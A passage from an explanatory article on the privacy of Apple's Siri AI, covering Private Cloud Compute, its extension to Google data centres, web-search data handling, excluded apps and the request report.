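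The relay and the small groups of servers protect against an attacker who takes over one server. The system that assigns servers can't identify who sent a request, so the attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to the compromised server and would see only a small share of all users' requests.

Outsiders can inspect the software that runs on Apple's servers. Apple publishes every version in a log, and nobody can remove one without others noticing. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running the software on a Mac, along with the source code of some important components. The company pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that can run any program on the servers, and up to $250,000 for a way to access users' requests from outside the protected system.

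However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish the software. During that time, a phone can confirm that the server is running a logged release, but researchers may not yet have been able to examine it. A deliberate back door would leave permanent evidence, which should deter Apple from adding one, but it could still expose requests before anyone found it.

### What the user still has to trust

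The user has to trust the chips, the cryptography and the factory that built the server. Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, and an outside observer monitors later checks, but users can't repeat any of this. Apple also writes the phone software that checks the servers. VentureBeat lists further risks, including rogue employees, weaknesses in the relay and the difficulty of confirming that the live servers always run the published software.

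Flaws of this kind have turned up in a comparable system, the protected servers that WhatsApp uses to summarise encrypted messages. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, commissioned an audit before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that undermined the promised privacy, all of which Meta fixed. Some of the danger came from "unmeasured inputs", meaning data that a server reads but its software fingerprint doesn't cover. For example, someone could change an uncovered settings file and alter the server's behaviour without changing the fingerprint.

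A separate test also suggests caution about the label "private". Security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that the marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which offers only models on protected hardware. The sample is very small, and the test didn't involve Apple.

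Private Cloud Compute also does nothing to prevent false answers or prompt injection.

### The move into Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to data centres it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the requirements are unchanged, but AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on different hardware, with NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel main processors and a Google security chip called Titan. The user therefore depends on more companies to design their chips well, and on Google to protect the buildings.

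Apple added safeguards to compensate. It keeps a ledger of the Google hardware in the system and can't remove entries without being detected. For parts that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, security systems from at least two independent manufacturers must verify the software, so an attacker who had broken only one manufacturer's system would still fail the check. Apple controls the software, and its devices won't send data to a server running anything Apple hasn't approved.

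Apple said the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. It promised outside researchers the same depth of access to these servers as to its own, and said details would follow. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide and research documents were due later in the year, and that Apple had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it was using. Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's.

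### What leaves the phone when Siri searches the web

Siri AI's web searches have different privacy terms. Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, says that when Siri needs the web, Apple may receive all or part of the request and may store it.

| Question | What Apple's privacy pages say |
|---|---|
| What text goes out? | The request or part of it. Search data in general may also include context, topics of interest and the apps the person uses |
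| Who receives it? | Apple, and unnamed service providers that may process and store data for it |
| Is it linked to the user? | Not to the Apple Account. A random identifier changes several times an hour |
| Does location go with it? | It may, unless the user turns this off. Apple may also estimate a region from the IP address |
| How long does Apple keep it? | The search page gives no period |
| Which company supplies the results? | Not stated |
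| What works in airplane mode? | Not stated |

*Siri, Dictation & Privacy* allows Apple to keep transcripts of requests for up to two years, or longer for a small subset that staff have reviewed. These terms may not apply to Siri AI, because the page is from February 2026, seven months before Siri AI came out.

For the lithium question, Apple might receive the words "lithium hand tremor", an approximate location and an identifier that lasts for minutes. Apple would have trouble linking that search to one made a week later, but searches made within a few minutes could share an identifier, and the words themselves can be revealing. According to the search page, search information sent to Apple doesn't include results showing files or content on the device, but the page doesn't say whether the text of a Siri query can include a detail the model has just read in an email.

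In Private Cloud Compute, an outside relay hides the user's IP address. On its search page, Apple describes no such relay for Siri's web searches and says it may use the address to estimate the user's region. Apple doesn't explain whether the phone sends the query directly or a protected server sends it after reading the request. It also doesn't say whether the unnamed search provider sees an IP address.

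Apple uses stronger protection for some narrower lookups. Apple describes private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets the phone fetch an item from a database without revealing which item it fetched. The phone uses it, for example, to find a ready-made picture that matches a phrase the user often types, and in visual searches, which identify what the camera sees. Judging by Tiptoe, doing this for the whole web would take a lot of computation and traffic, which might be why Apple does not offer it.

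In its 2024 account of Private Cloud Compute, Apple objected that researchers generally cannot check a cloud service's claim that it does not log certain data. The same objection applies to Apple's own promise not to link searches to an account. When a Siri request needs current information, its privacy can therefore depend on a company's policy rather than on a guarantee that outsiders can partly verify.

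Users can stop Apple from storing searches to improve its search service by turning off "Help Apple Improve Search", but Apple will still store Siri's searches if they have allowed data sharing to improve Siri. That setting is in a different menu. Miller reports that iOS 27 also added an opt-in for sharing data to improve Apple's models.

In airplane mode, the two on-device models, the content index and the tools for acting in apps should still be available, because none of them needs a server. Siri AI could probably find a hotel booking in an email that the phone has already downloaded. It couldn't check today's news, or create an image, because image creation requires a server model. Apple doesn't publish a list of which Siri requests work offline, so users have to test them with airplane mode on and Wi-Fi off.

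### A notice for Google's servers

In July 2026, Apple began asking permission before some features send data to Google Cloud. Christoffel found the notice in both iOS 26 and the test version of iOS 27 (*Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, 2026). Chawake also reports that it appears before the phone sends anything (*Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone’s AI features*, 2026).

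The examples in MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) are tools that generate shapes in Apple's office apps and in Freeform, its digital whiteboard. None is a question to Siri, although Apple says Cloud Pro handles its most demanding tasks. In the popup, Apple tells users that Google will process the prompt or image but is not allowed to train its models on the data or keep it long-term. Users can allow a single request or select "always allow".

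The notice is useful to someone who doesn't want Google involved on any terms, but it is less helpful as a guide to risk. A request to Google's servers is encrypted so that Google shouldn't be able to read it, and no data is kept afterward if the system works as designed. Apple may keep a record of a web search, yet its privacy pages don't describe a similar question before Siri searches the web.

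### Defaults, device search and excluded apps

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, examined the new defaults in the week of the launch. In *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, Klosowski (2026) considers Siri far more powerful than before, but "at the cost of deeper access." Once a user enables it, Siri shares a search box with Spotlight, the phone's built-in search, so people who pull down on the screen to find an app or a contact are also using Siri.

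This makes it harder to keep local and remote searches apart. Typing a friend's name used to feel like looking through an address book. Spotlight could already send queries to Apple for web suggestions, so the change is smaller than it looks, but a search box that also accepts conversation encourages longer and more personal questions.

Apple says the assistant needs the deeper access because it must have personal information to be useful. It also says that the software identifies only the data a model needs for the task, and that Apple has no access to that data and does not store it. The assistant uses servers for requests that need more computing power than a phone has, and searches the web for requests that need recent information.

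The EFF worried mainly about encrypted messages. Its campaign had asked for a setting to stop the phone's AI from accessing a particular app, even if some features no longer worked. In October, Klosowski (2026) reported in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that Apple had added one in iOS 27.2. He had found the launch controls confusing and worried that messages might leave the phone without the user knowing. Excluding an app also stops Siri from reading it on the screen, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026).

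Each user has to find that setting and choose the apps. If one person in a conversation excludes a messaging app and the other doesn't, the second person's assistant can still read both people's messages. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that protected servers don't resolve this. Secure messaging assumes that only the participants can read a conversation, and a server that decrypts a message, even briefly, is one more place where a flaw could expose it.

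In November, the messaging app Signal began blocking AI assistants from private chats by default on iPhones and Android phones, rather than leaving the decision to each user, according to Klosowski (2026) in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*. Cluley, in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*, links the change to the fact that Apple's and Google's assistants can read the screen. The change is less convenient for anyone who wants Siri to turn a Signal message into a calendar entry.

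### Can a user tell where a request went?

The Apple Intelligence & PCC Report is a log of requests sent to Private Cloud Compute and to outside services such as ChatGPT. Users turn it on in the privacy settings, choose how long a period it should cover and export it as a file after making some requests.

| Path | Permission beforehand | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On the device | Not needed | No entry |
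| Private Cloud Compute | For some features that use Google's servers | In the report, if it was on |
| Web search | None described | Not mentioned |
| ChatGPT | For each request, by default | In the report, if it was on |

Users usually can't know which path a request will take before they send it, because Apple doesn't publish the rule that decides. The same question might take a different path on an older phone or after an update. If the report was on, a user can later identify a request that went to a protected server, but Apple doesn't say whether the report shows whose data centre it was.

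A missing entry is weaker evidence that a request stayed on the phone. The report may leave out recent requests if face or fingerprint recognition is temporarily off, and Apple doesn't say that the report covers web searches. Asking the question again with the network off shows whether the phone can answer it alone, but not whether it did so the first time.

Siri can already send requests to ChatGPT through an extension, which is off until the user enables it, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* (December 2025). If Siri's software finds that ChatGPT might help with a request, it asks the user before sending it, unless the user has asked for ChatGPT by name or turned confirmation off. The extension hides the user's IP address from OpenAI but passes on a general location. For people without a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not train on the request and may store it only if the law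 requires it.

As written, these terms limit storage more strictly than the terms for Siri's own web searches. Apple doesn't describe asking users before Siri sends it a question that it may keep, even though it asks before sending one to another company that mostly can't keep it. Apple may reason that people who use Siri have already agreed to deal with Apple.

Asking before every lookup has drawbacks. If someone makes 30 requests a day and a third need the web, they would be asked for permission ten times a day and would probably soon choose "always allow", if the notice offered it. The notice would also have to show the query, since a user might approve "search the web?" but object to "lithium tremor bipolar". If the user refuses, a small model has to answer from memory, with the gaps and outdated facts seen in the gpt-oss tests.

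Automatic routing suits most requests better than asking for approval each time, because few people want to approve a search for an eclipse date. It works badly for the occasional question that a person would rather keep on the phone, and they have no way to mark it in advance. Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automated tasks, offers some of this control. Users can choose which model a shortcut runs and separately decide whether it may use the web, with a switch called "Use Broad World Knowledge". Someone could build a shortcut for health questions that uses the on-device model with the switch off, and leave everything else to Siri.
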